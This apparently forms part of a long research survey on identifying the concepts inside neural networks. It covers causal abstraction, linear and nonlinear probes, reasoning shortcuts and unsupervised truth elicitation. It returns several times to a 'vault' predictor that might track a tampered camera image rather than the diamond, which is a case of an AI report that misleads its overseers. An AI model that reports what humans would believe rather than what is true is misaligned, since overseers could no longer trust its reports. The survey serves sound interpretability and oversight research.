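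The same irregularity could greatly reduce the number of concepts a developer has to identify. Assigning a million names to a million points takes about 18.5 million bits if nothing else is known. But suppose the developer knows how the named concepts link to one another and which relation in the network corresponds to those links. Identifying 60 randomly chosen concepts takes about 1,200 bits, and the chance that even one pair of the remaining points has the same pattern of links to those 60 is less than one in a million. The links therefore almost certainly determine all the other names. This gives some support to the view that a few bits are enough, but the calculation holds only for random patterns of links.

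### Problems with answers that are hard to find

As computers came into use in the 1960s, researchers turned from undecidability to how much time and memory a problem takes, according to *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*. Results about time and memory are more relevant to a finite network, because a program can be certain to answer a question eventually and still need too much of either to be practical. For instance, Tarski found an algorithm that settles every first-order sentence about the addition and multiplication of real numbers. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that some true sentences of length n have no proof shorter than 2^(cn), where c is a positive constant, as *Proving that proving is hard* (2010) describes.

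In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) considers an AI system whose instructions contain n ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, giving 2^n readings. Constraints rule out some combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any reading satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. This means that a proposed reading is quick to check, but a method that always found a valid one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

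The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into one about meanings. In 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves three variables, as in "A or not B or C". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two values into the term's two meanings, and each condition into a constraint. A reading satisfies the constraints exactly when the corresponding values solve the 3-SAT problem.

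Young gives an example with three instructions. "Be helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or also correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Doing what users ask is incompatible with not recording conversations, and correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and no instruction has the same meaning in all five. A consistent reading exists, but identifying the intended one still takes 2.32 bits, compared with 3 before the constraints.

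So a positive answer would tell a developer little, because the developer needs to know whether the constraints leave only the intended reading. Young conjectures, but does not prove, that it is even harder to check whether all the remaining readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In both cases the difficulty is computational, because the constraints already determine which readings remain and the problem is working out which ones they are.

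Young goes too far in also arguing that a system which responds quickly to complex instructions cannot have checked them completely. NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case time grows with the size of the problem, and a computer can check eight readings almost instantly. Each constraint in the example links only two terms, and fast methods exist for problems of that form, however many terms there are. Young argues that even if typical cases are easier, an adversary will look for the worst ones. Young's suggestion that developers write instructions with few dependencies between them seems sensible whether or not a system attempts a complete check.

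Young also cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no verification method can be fast for every such network, but a method could still work well on particular ones.

In an online discussion of ontology identification, one participant complained that any successful AI system has to get around theorems like these, so thinking about them gives no practical guidance. The main example was Rice's theorem, and another was that many instances of NP-hard problems are easy to solve. The complaint is reasonable for most of the results here, but less so for Padoa's method, because finding two readings that fit all the evidence shows the developer which cases need a label.

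Another participant accepted the comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible rules. Learners have generalised well in many experiments, presumably because the world is far more orderly than a random rule, so machine-learning researchers don't worry much about those theorems. The participant thought that translating between a system's concepts and ours might be easy for similar reasons, but had not seen comparable evidence that it is.

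## Which ways of reading a network should count?

Every reading of a finite network is computable, so a developer needs a stricter test than computability. The most common one is causal. If a state stands for a concept, changing the state should have the effects that changing the concept would have. The number of readings that pass this test depends heavily on which mappings from activations to concepts the developer allows.

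### Swapping one value for another

Causal abstraction is an account of what it takes for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and answers yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning one.

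The natural algorithm first checks each pair, which gives two yes/no values, "left pair matches" and "right pair matches". It then answers yes if the two values agree.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher picks out the part of its state that supposedly holds "left pair matches" and runs the network on two inputs. The first is two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, so the correct answer is no. The second starts with a diamond and a square. The researcher copies the chosen part of the state from the second run into the first. If the reading is right, this changes "left pair matches" from yes to no. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the network should change its answer to yes.

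Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. A reading's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after a corresponding swap. Researchers measure it on cases they did not use to find the reading. On a yes/no task, guessing scores about 50%.

Geiger and his co-authors give a small handmade network in which the right reading is easy to see. Each item is a number. One neuron in the first layer computes the first item minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two neurons are equal exactly when the items match, so together they encode whether the left pair matches.

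Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search of a network trained on the same task found no group of neurons that worked, but they found the algorithm after rotating the space of a layer's activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, converts the activations to new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, converts back and continues the run. Gradient descent adjusts the conversion, or alignment map, until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The map has to be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be a rotation.

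### A perfect score on an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function and five assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task gets a perfect score on every network that performs the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. It must be possible to number the inputs one, two, three and so on, as it is for texts and digital images. Every layer has to keep different inputs distinct. Sutter and his co-authors proved that untrained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly do this if one ignores rounding. Every layer also needs, for each possible answer, some state that leads to it. The network needs enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer, and it has to answer correctly when nobody intervenes.

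The proof relies on the fact that a network uses very few of its possible states. It has only as many ordinary states as inputs, but there are uncountably many lists of real numbers. The map can therefore give each ordinary state new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. The coordinate for "left pair matches" then identifies the entire input, and a lookup table converts it to a yes or a no.

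A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, and the map has to convert the result back into some state of the network. The proof computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, then picks an unused state from which the network gives that answer. In the example, one coordinate identifies the input with the diamond and the square, and the spare coordinate identifies the original input. Together they determine that neither pair counts as matching and that the answer should be yes. The map therefore does all the comparing, and the network only produces the answer. Trout's "Gödelizers", which build an interpretation around whatever the teacher would say, work in much the same way.

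Unlike most of the theorems from logic, this one does not seem to depend on infinity in any important way. A layer of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible states, so any list of inputs and swaps that a person could test should leave plenty of states unused.

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so the team also trained some maps. For the matching task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate. When the maps were rotations, the score for the two-step algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network handles the two pairs separately only in its earlier layers. With a more powerful map, a reversible neural network of ten layers, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so there was no longer evidence that the separate handling was limited to the earlier layers. Another algorithm,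 which copies the first item and does everything else in one later step, scored about 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the network retained the first item but the map was too small to extract it.

The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained network cannot do the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it answers with the name that has appeared only once. The team tested this algorithm on four sizes of Pythia model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, yet nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of all four sizes.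 A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm, because the algorithm can come from training the map.

Simpler maps became sufficient as the network learned. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. A rotation came close only once training had finished, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance. A natural explanation is that the network learned to do computation that the map had to do earlier. The scores don't cleanly separate the map's contribution from the network's, though, since even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

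### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Powerful maps are only part of the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, and read the neurons without any rotation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

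They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task without the rest, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then assigned each neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", in every way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms that build "exclusive or" from simpler operations and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such groups, including some for each algorithm.

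If all 45,702 explanations were equally likely, picking one would take 15.5 bits. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, or from about 5 bits to 20. The median number of groups that passed the intervention test rose from 8 to 3,700, or from 3 bits to 12. No network had only one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because the team skipped the densest circuits.

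The number of explanations overstates how much they conflict, because a network can compute the same value in two places, and then both locations are correct. Tiny networks trained on a single task may also exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several operations at once, although the decrease levelled off after four. But scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

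Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. The team also considers whether uniqueness matters, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. That comparison is reassuring only if the rival readings agree everywhere, and the two in the vault example do not.

### Allowing only linear readings

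The usual way to exclude the maps that Sutter et al. trained is to assume that a network encodes information in linear subspaces of its activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A linear subspace can be one direction or a flat region spanned by several.

Assuming that a network's concepts can be read with linear rules greatly reduces the information needed to specify each rule. For 20 yes/no values, a linear rule gives each value a weight, adds up the weights of the values that are on, and compares the total with a threshold. There are fewer than 2^400 such rules, so picking one takes under 400 bits, compared with about a million for an arbitrary rule. The assumption supplies the rest of the information, which is wrong if the assumption is false.

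There is some reason to expect linear maps to find the variables a network represents. Later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract, and researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness and grammar. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, this work assumes that a linear map will find a variable if it is there at all. The studies show that linear maps often work, but not what they miss.

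Whether a representation is linear can depend on which concept one looks for. The first study of a network trained on Othello moves found a nonlinear representation of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by asking whether a tile belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

The clearest counterexamples come from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some that were trained to repeat sequences of symbols encoded a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction, so one line could hold the same symbol at several positions. Larger language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues count these among the strong evidence for nonlinear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues know of no nonlinear causal variable in any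 large pretrained language model. They disagree partly about definitions, because a circle lies in a plane and a looser version of the hypothesis allows a concept to occupy several dimensions.

Even if the hypothesis is true, much of the ambiguity remains. Reading neurons directly is a special case of a linear map, so allowing rotations can only add to the explanations that Méloux and his co-authors counted. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that a swap within a linear subspace can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, although others have replied that this depends on how one defines a cause. In the vault example, both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the picture shows a diamond" might well be represented linearly.

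### Charging for a complicated reading

Researchers can penalise readings that use complicated maps instead of banning those maps. They faced the same problem with probes several years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can memorise its labels.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so a probe can only memorise them. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Researchers have since applied this check to causal abstraction.

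Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, measures a probe's complexity and its mistakes in the same unit, bits. If someone already has a network's activations, sending them 10,000 yes/no labels directly, half of them yes, takes 10,000 bits. If a probe takes 500 bits to describe and is wrong in 1% of cases, sending the probe and the corrections takes about 1,300 bits. A probe that makes no mistakes but takes 5,000 bits to describe is worse by this measure.

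The result depends on the code used to describe probes. A code that makes linear probes short favours linear readings, so choosing it partly reintroduces the assumption of linearity. Sutter and his co-authors note that the probing literature never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity. Their results give some support for penalizing complexity, since a random network needed a much more complex map than a trained one. There is also evidence that networks learn in ways that favour short descriptions, in which case a short reading is more likely to match what the network does.

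Penalizing long readings works well against lookup tables but does little to separate two short readings that fit the same labels. In the case that worries Christiano and colleagues, the human simulator is the shorter reading.

### Asking what a reading predicts

Geiger and his co-authors accept that, with no limit on the maps, every network implements every algorithm for its task. They are willing to keep this as a minimal definition of implementation, because such a map shows how to control the network. But they object that the map may explain very little. A good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

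They require that a state carry information about a property, that the network use this information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property before it counts as representing it. The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a network treats one pair of different items as matching and gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that its state for "left pair matches" misrepresents the pair. But another algorithm that includes this one exception fits the network perfectly, and on that reading the network made no mistake.

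Description length may not settle whether an exception is an error or part of the concept. Picking out the one exceptional pair from a million possible pairs takes 20 bits either way. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, perhaps because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error to correct. A developer needs some such rule to interpret the vault's predictor, which can also be wrong.

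A more practical test is to try a reading on new inputs. A child who has learned the matching algorithm with shapes and faces should be able to apply it to arrows pointing up or down. Similarly, a reading that fits how a network works should also apply to new inputs, while a lookup table has no entry for arrows. Jing Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model will handle variations on a task. In one variation, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, but the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

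Experiments by Sutter et al. also support this test. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score fell to a low level. Geiger et al. go further and describe the maps as impossible to learn even with multilayer reversible networks, but this is true for only one of the three algorithms in the matching experiment. The maps for the other two could be learned and worked on new examples of the same kind, so a test on similar data would not have exposed them.

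Requiring a reading to generalise adds information, because every new case on which the remaining readings disagree can eliminate some of them. Some of these cases need no label. In the vault example, a developer could switch off a candidate state and have the model predict what happens when someone weighs the diamond the next day. The prediction should change if the state means "the diamond is in the vault", but not if it means only "the picture shows a diamond". But the developer has to think of a consequence that separates the two readings and decide which new cases a reading ought to cover.

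### What the evidence entitles someone to conclude

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should say exactly which question they can answer with their evidence. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, which has three levels: correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

The main example is refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they are the only refusal mechanism or that they will work against a new kind of attack. To say that a particular change would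 have stopped a particular harmful answer, a researcher also has to specify what else stays fixed.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half were worded in ways that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because the study treated verbs such as "encodes" as causal, though many researchers may use them loosely.

Moving up the ladder doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because any set of experiments leaves a class of readings it cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. How much ambiguity a developer can tolerate depends on the task. Steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of its knowledge requires the individual element.

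Joshi and other colleagues also developed a method that narrows the class without labels. It uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. For ten concepts, a developer would need about 22 bits to name them and 10 more to say which end of each scale means "more". So few bits are enough because the rest of the information comes from how the concepts vary in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them, and the same is true of the diamond and its picture.

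### Reading beliefs from mechanisms

Identifying concepts may not be enough. Chalmers points out that a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, wants or merely supposes. He calls for propositional interpretability, which would identify attitudes such as belief and desire together with what they are about. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's main goals, judgements and probabilities as they change.

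The idea goes back to a problem Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Developers can record nearly every computational fact about a network, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

Present methods cover only parts of the task. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the words "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt, then put back the original activations one layer at a time to find which layers restore the answer "Paris". They can then edit the layer they found so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model still doesn't answer "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

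A separate probe usually has to be trained for each proposition. With 100 names and 50 countries, there are 5,000 propositions about who lives where. Jiahai Feng and colleagues avoided training 5,000 probes by using one kind of probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country. This works because each proposition pairs a name with a country, provided that the network combines its concepts in the same way.

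Even someone who knew all of a network's computations could not determine its beliefs without a theory of what makes a state a belief with a particular content. Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory exists and that one may not be possible. Such a theory would contain the bits that the experiments leave out, including some version of Lewis's preference for natural properties. Researchers would have to supply those bits only once for all concepts, and perhaps for many networks. The theory would also have to distinguish the predictor's own belief that the diamond is in the vault from its representation of what a person watching the screen believes, since the concepts "diamond" and "vault" are active in both.

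## How many labels or experiments a concept takes

Once a developer has decided which readings to allow, the number of labels needed depends largely on who chooses the cases to label. Suppose a state in the vault's predictor gives every clip a whole-number score from 1 to 1,023, and the concept applies to all clips at or above some cutoff. The cutoff can be any whole number from 1 to 1,024, where 1,024 means the concept never applies, so specifying it takes 10 bits.

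A developer who chooses the clips can find the cutoff with 10 labels, each of which halves the remaining range. Someone who already knows the cutoff can convey it with two labelled clips, one just below the cutoff labelled no and one exactly at it labelled yes. Two yes/no answers carry at most two bits, so the rest of the information is in the choice of clips. If clips arrive at random and every score is equally common, both of those clips will have turned up after about 1,500 labels on average.

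The teaching dimension of a set of rules is the number of labeled examples that a teacher who knows the right rule needs, in the worst case, to identify it to a learner. It is 2 for the cutoffs, but it can be far larger than the number of bits needed to pick a rule. Suppose the candidates are a state D and 1,024 other states, each of which differs from D only under its own kind of tampering. Picking one candidate takes about 10 bits. If the right one is not D, the teacher can identify it with a single label, for the kind of tampering where it differs from D. If it is D, the teacher needs 1,024 labels, one for each kind of tampering, because each label rules out only one alternative.

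### Random labels

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) studies when the examples in a language model's prompt leave only one possible answer to a new question. It gives exact numbers for a family of rules that includes parity. With 20 yes/no features, for example, a parity rule picks some of them and answers yes when an odd number of those are on. There are 2^20 such rules, so specifying one takes 20 bits.

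Each random label either halves the remaining parity rules or, if it already follows from earlier labels, adds nothing. The chance that n random labels leave only one rule is

(1 − 2^(−n)) × (1 − 2^(1−n)) × … × (1 − 2^(19−n))

This comes to 0.29 for 20 labels and 0.97 for 25. Random labels are therefore almost as good as chosen ones for parity, but about 150 times worse for the cutoffs.

Partial information is much less useful for parity, though. After 15 informative labels, 32 rules remain, and all 32 agree on only about one new case in 32. After 100 random labels on the cutoff problem, about 20 cutoffs remain on average, but they all agree on about 98% of clips. So a developer who is missing about five bits may know almost nothing about new cases or may already have a nearly correct reading, depending on the concept.

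Alpay and Alakkad also proved that finding the smallest set of examples that determines the answer to a given question is NP-complete, even when the only possible answers are yes and no. A developer with far more labels than necessary may therefore have no quick way to tell which ones were needed.

A standard bound from learning theory covers any finite candidate set, provided that the labels are correct and one candidate fits them all. A reading that is wrong in at least a fraction ε of cases fits m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With N candidates, the chance that any reading this bad survives is at most N × (1 − ε)^m. To bring that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

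m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the developer wants to be 99% sure that the surviving reading is wrong in less than 1% of cases, each bit in the candidate set requires about 69 labels, and the required confidence adds another 460 or so. The 25 bits for naming an entry in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet become about 2,200 labels. The 13,600 bits for a direction in a layer of 4,096 numbers become about 943,000, or nearly a year of labelling without a break at thirty seconds each. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a probe can need far fewer labels in practice.

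They also guarantee little about rare cases. If someone tampers with the camera in one clip in 10,000, "the picture shows a diamond" is wrong in at most 0.01% of clips, so it easily meets the 1% limit. Lowering the limit to 0.01% raises the number of labels the dictionary needs to about 219,000. Only about 22 of those would be for tampered clips, and the guarantee would depend on the labellers getting them right.

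### Answers that never fix the concepts behind them

More labels help specify a concept only if the remaining candidate meanings predict different labels for some examples. Suppose a network sees photographs of two switches, and people label each photograph only by whether the switches are in different positions. One part of the network classifies each switch as up or down, and a fixed rule answers yes when the two classifications differ. If the network swaps up and down for both switches, the rule still gives the right answer for every photograph. However many photographs people label this way, they still need one more bit to specify whether the network has swapped up and down. Labeling one switch as up or down supplies that bit.

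In a neurosymbolic system, a network turns an image into named concepts, and a logical rule turns those concepts into an answer. People usually label only the answers, so the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the system answers correctly using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

The number of shortcuts depends on what the network can look at. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) work through the case of two yes/no concepts, such as whether each of two switches is up. If the network has to read each switch separately, only the correct reading and the one that swaps up and down fit the labels. If it can use the whole photograph to read each switch, 16 of the 256 possible readings fit, so the labels leave four bits unspecified. For example, the network could report "both down" whenever both switches are up and get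 everything else right. Labelling one switch in each of the four combinations would supply the four bits.

Sums of handwritten digits leave no such freedom if the network reads each digit separately and people label every possible pair. Two sevens make 14, so the network has to read a seven as 7, and the same argument fixes the other digits. If the network processes both digits together, it could, for instance, read any of the ten pairs that add up to 9 as any of the ten. In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of possible readings by M^M. Across all 19 possible sums, it would take about 261 more bits to specify the correct reading, even with every pair labelled.

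Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the general method, which is to count the mappings from true concepts to reported ones for which the rule gives the right answer on every training example. For each of three neurosymbolic systems, they also trained models on the sums of all pairs of digits until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut. When the models had to read each digit separately, none did. The same change reduced the share from 100% to zero when the task was the parity of three yes/no concepts.

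These experiments support the count more strongly than one might expect, because training nearly always found one of the other readings. Such readings can exist without training finding them, and the case for scrambled readings in the vault included no evidence that it would. However, the tasks are tiny, and the researchers built the systems around a fixed list of concepts.

A shortcut doesn't affect a model's decisions while the task stays the same, but it makes the explanations wrong from the start. Suppose a self-driving car has to stop for pedestrians and red lights, and its network reports every pedestrian as a red light. The car stops whenever it should, but its explanation for stopping is a red light even when there is only a pedestrian. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during one.

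### What removes a shortcut

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the range of training examples, the training objective and the design of the network. A developer can try to change any of these. Sometimes a few more examples are enough. Suppose people have labelled only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit, and picking out the correct one takes another 5.9 bits. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The first new sum fixes the value of the five, and therefore the four. The second then fixes the three, and therefore the two.

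Training on a second task can also help, because few wrong interpretations of the concepts fit both tasks. In one of the 2023 experiments, models saw only three pairs of digits. Models trained to add the digits got almost none of them right, and their concepts scored about 0 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. Models trained to multiply them scored between 38 and 78, and models trained to do both scored at least 98.

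In a harder test, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This lets a network confuse even digits with odd ones, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. All the models read each digit separately, but they still scored below 1 for their concepts and 85 to 99 for the sums. The team tried labelling some of the concepts, requiring the network to rebuild the image from its predicted concepts, and encouraging it to use all the digits equally often. None of these remedies worked reliably on its own. Using all three raised the concept scores to 96 and 99 in two of the systems, but only to 47 in the third.

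Requiring the network to rebuild the image is a sensible but incomplete remedy. It stops the network from reporting two different digits as the same one, because the report would not determine which digit to draw. It doesn't stop the network from consistently swapping two digits, because the swapped report contains just as much information.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, these labels raised one system's average concept score from 39 to about 61, while its score for choosing the right action fell from 71 to 68. A network trained only on the concept labels reached 60, so the remaining errors were probably due to the difficulty of the images and the quality of the labels. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that, in the worst case, a flexible network could fit every labelled combination of concepts and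 still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes/no concepts have about two million combinations.

Labels on the final answer can also be an inefficient way to teach concepts, even when those labels determine the concepts. The overview describes a guarantee by Wang and colleagues for networks that read each item separately and rules such as addition. If each answer depends on k items, the number of examples sufficient to bring the share of misread items below ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε^k. For pairs of digits, halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many when people label the digits directly.

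Bortolotti and colleagues built a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. It turns the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the readings that fit, then approximately counts those solutions. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that a shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can always quickly confirm that none exists. Finding the smallest change to the rules that removes every shortcut is also hard.

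The 2026 paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Checking whether swapping two concepts leaves every answer unchanged is quick, but it can miss a shortcut. Suppose a network learns three hand signs only from who wins at rock, paper, scissors. Swapping rock and paper gives wrong results, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock fits every game. The reverse rotation fits too, so three readings remain, and identifying the correct one takes another 1.58 bits.

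A developer who can't count the shortcuts can train several models on the same labels and compare their concepts. If the models all give the right answers but their concepts differ, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that the models avoided shortcuts, because training may favour the same shortcut each time.

### Recovering concepts from how data vary

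Many researchers hoped to avoid labels by letting a network discover the independent factors behind its data, such as the colour, shape and position of an object. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose two independent factors follow the same bell curve, so that plotting them against each other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables, each a mixture of the old ones, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Data generated from either pair look the same, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is right. The same group later found that around a hundred labels could help a lot in choosing a good model.

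Later researchers studied what kind of extra data could replace the missing assumptions. They usually needed about as many environments as latent variables, where an environment is a data set collected under particular conditions. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) lowered this number in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* by trying to recover only the concepts of interest.

In their setting, a concept is a direction in the space of latent variables. These variables can produce the images or text in an arbitrarily complicated way, as long as different values give different data. One environment might contain photographs of all kinds of objects, and another might be filtered, perhaps imprecisely, to keep only dark red ones. They proved that, under mild assumptions, n + 2 environments are enough for n concepts. For 10 concepts in a space of 4,096 latent variables, that means 12 environments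 instead of about 4,096.

The theorem doesn't determine the zero point or scale of each concept, which matters little for most uses. It also leaves everything outside the chosen concepts unresolved, which is where the saving comes from. The filtering only selects data, so a developer could apply it without intervening on the network.

However, 12 environments can require more than 12 labels. The theorem applies to the exact distribution of the data in each environment, and it puts no upper bound on how many examples a developer needs to estimate those distributions. Someone also has to judge every item to filter the data. For the vault, a developer would need a set of clips in which the diamond is in the vault. If the person who selects them sees only the footage, they will select clips in which the picture shows a diamond, and the method will recover that concept instead.

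Even when every concept has accurate labels, a state that is supposed to express one concept can also carry information about another. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) discusses this problem, called concept leakage. Suppose a state that is supposed to express whether the diamond is in the vault is 0.9 when the diamond is there and the camera works, and 0.8 when the diamond is there and the camera is broken. Both values count as yes, so the state matches every label, and measuring its agreement with the labels does not detect the leakage. But later parts of the network can use the difference as information about the camera, so someone who changes the state from 0.9 to 0.8 will affect more than they intended.

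### Searching for truth without labels

The details of Burns and colleagues' search for truth without labels show where the missing bits come from. For each question, they make one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last. They then train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p and q, training minimises the total over all questions of

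(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first part is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part is 0 when either probability is 0, which prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. On ten language data sets, this method did better than asking the model directly.

The formula is symmetrical, so a probe that calls every true statement false scores as well as one that gets them all right. This is the same missing bit as in the two-switch case. Researchers normally supply it by scoring both versions against the correct answers and keeping the better one.

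In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that much more than one bit is missing. A probe can base its answers on any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they mention a bank. When a question has the property, the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0, and when it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score even if the property has nothing to do with truth. With 1,000 questions, 2^1000 patterns of answers get a perfect score, so 1,000 bits are missing.

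Restricting the probe to a direction does not help much with so few questions, because a linear probe on a layer of 4,096 numbers can normally produce almost any of these patterns for 1,000 questions. Requiring the probe to work on new questions narrows the choice, but many properties besides truth would also meet that requirement. The method therefore relies on truth being the most prominent property that takes opposite values in the two versions. Farquhar and colleagues showed that it often isn't. For example, when the prompt described a character's opinion, the probe could detect whether that character agreed with the statement rather than whether it was true.

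A newer method, from Wen and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), supplies more information by using the model's own predictions. It searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from the rest of the set. It was 77% accurate at checking solutions to school maths problems, compared with 67% for the method of Burns and colleagues, and 91% accurate at recognising common misconceptions, compared with 63%. At judging which of two chatbot answers was better, the scores were 68% and 53%. The comparison gave the older method an advantage, because its scores are for whichever layer and end of the direction worked best.

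Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that tests like these are too easy. In the usual data sets, truth is the most prominent property, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has an answer the model could know. They built data sets without these advantages and tested several methods on them, including some that train a probe on easy labelled questions.

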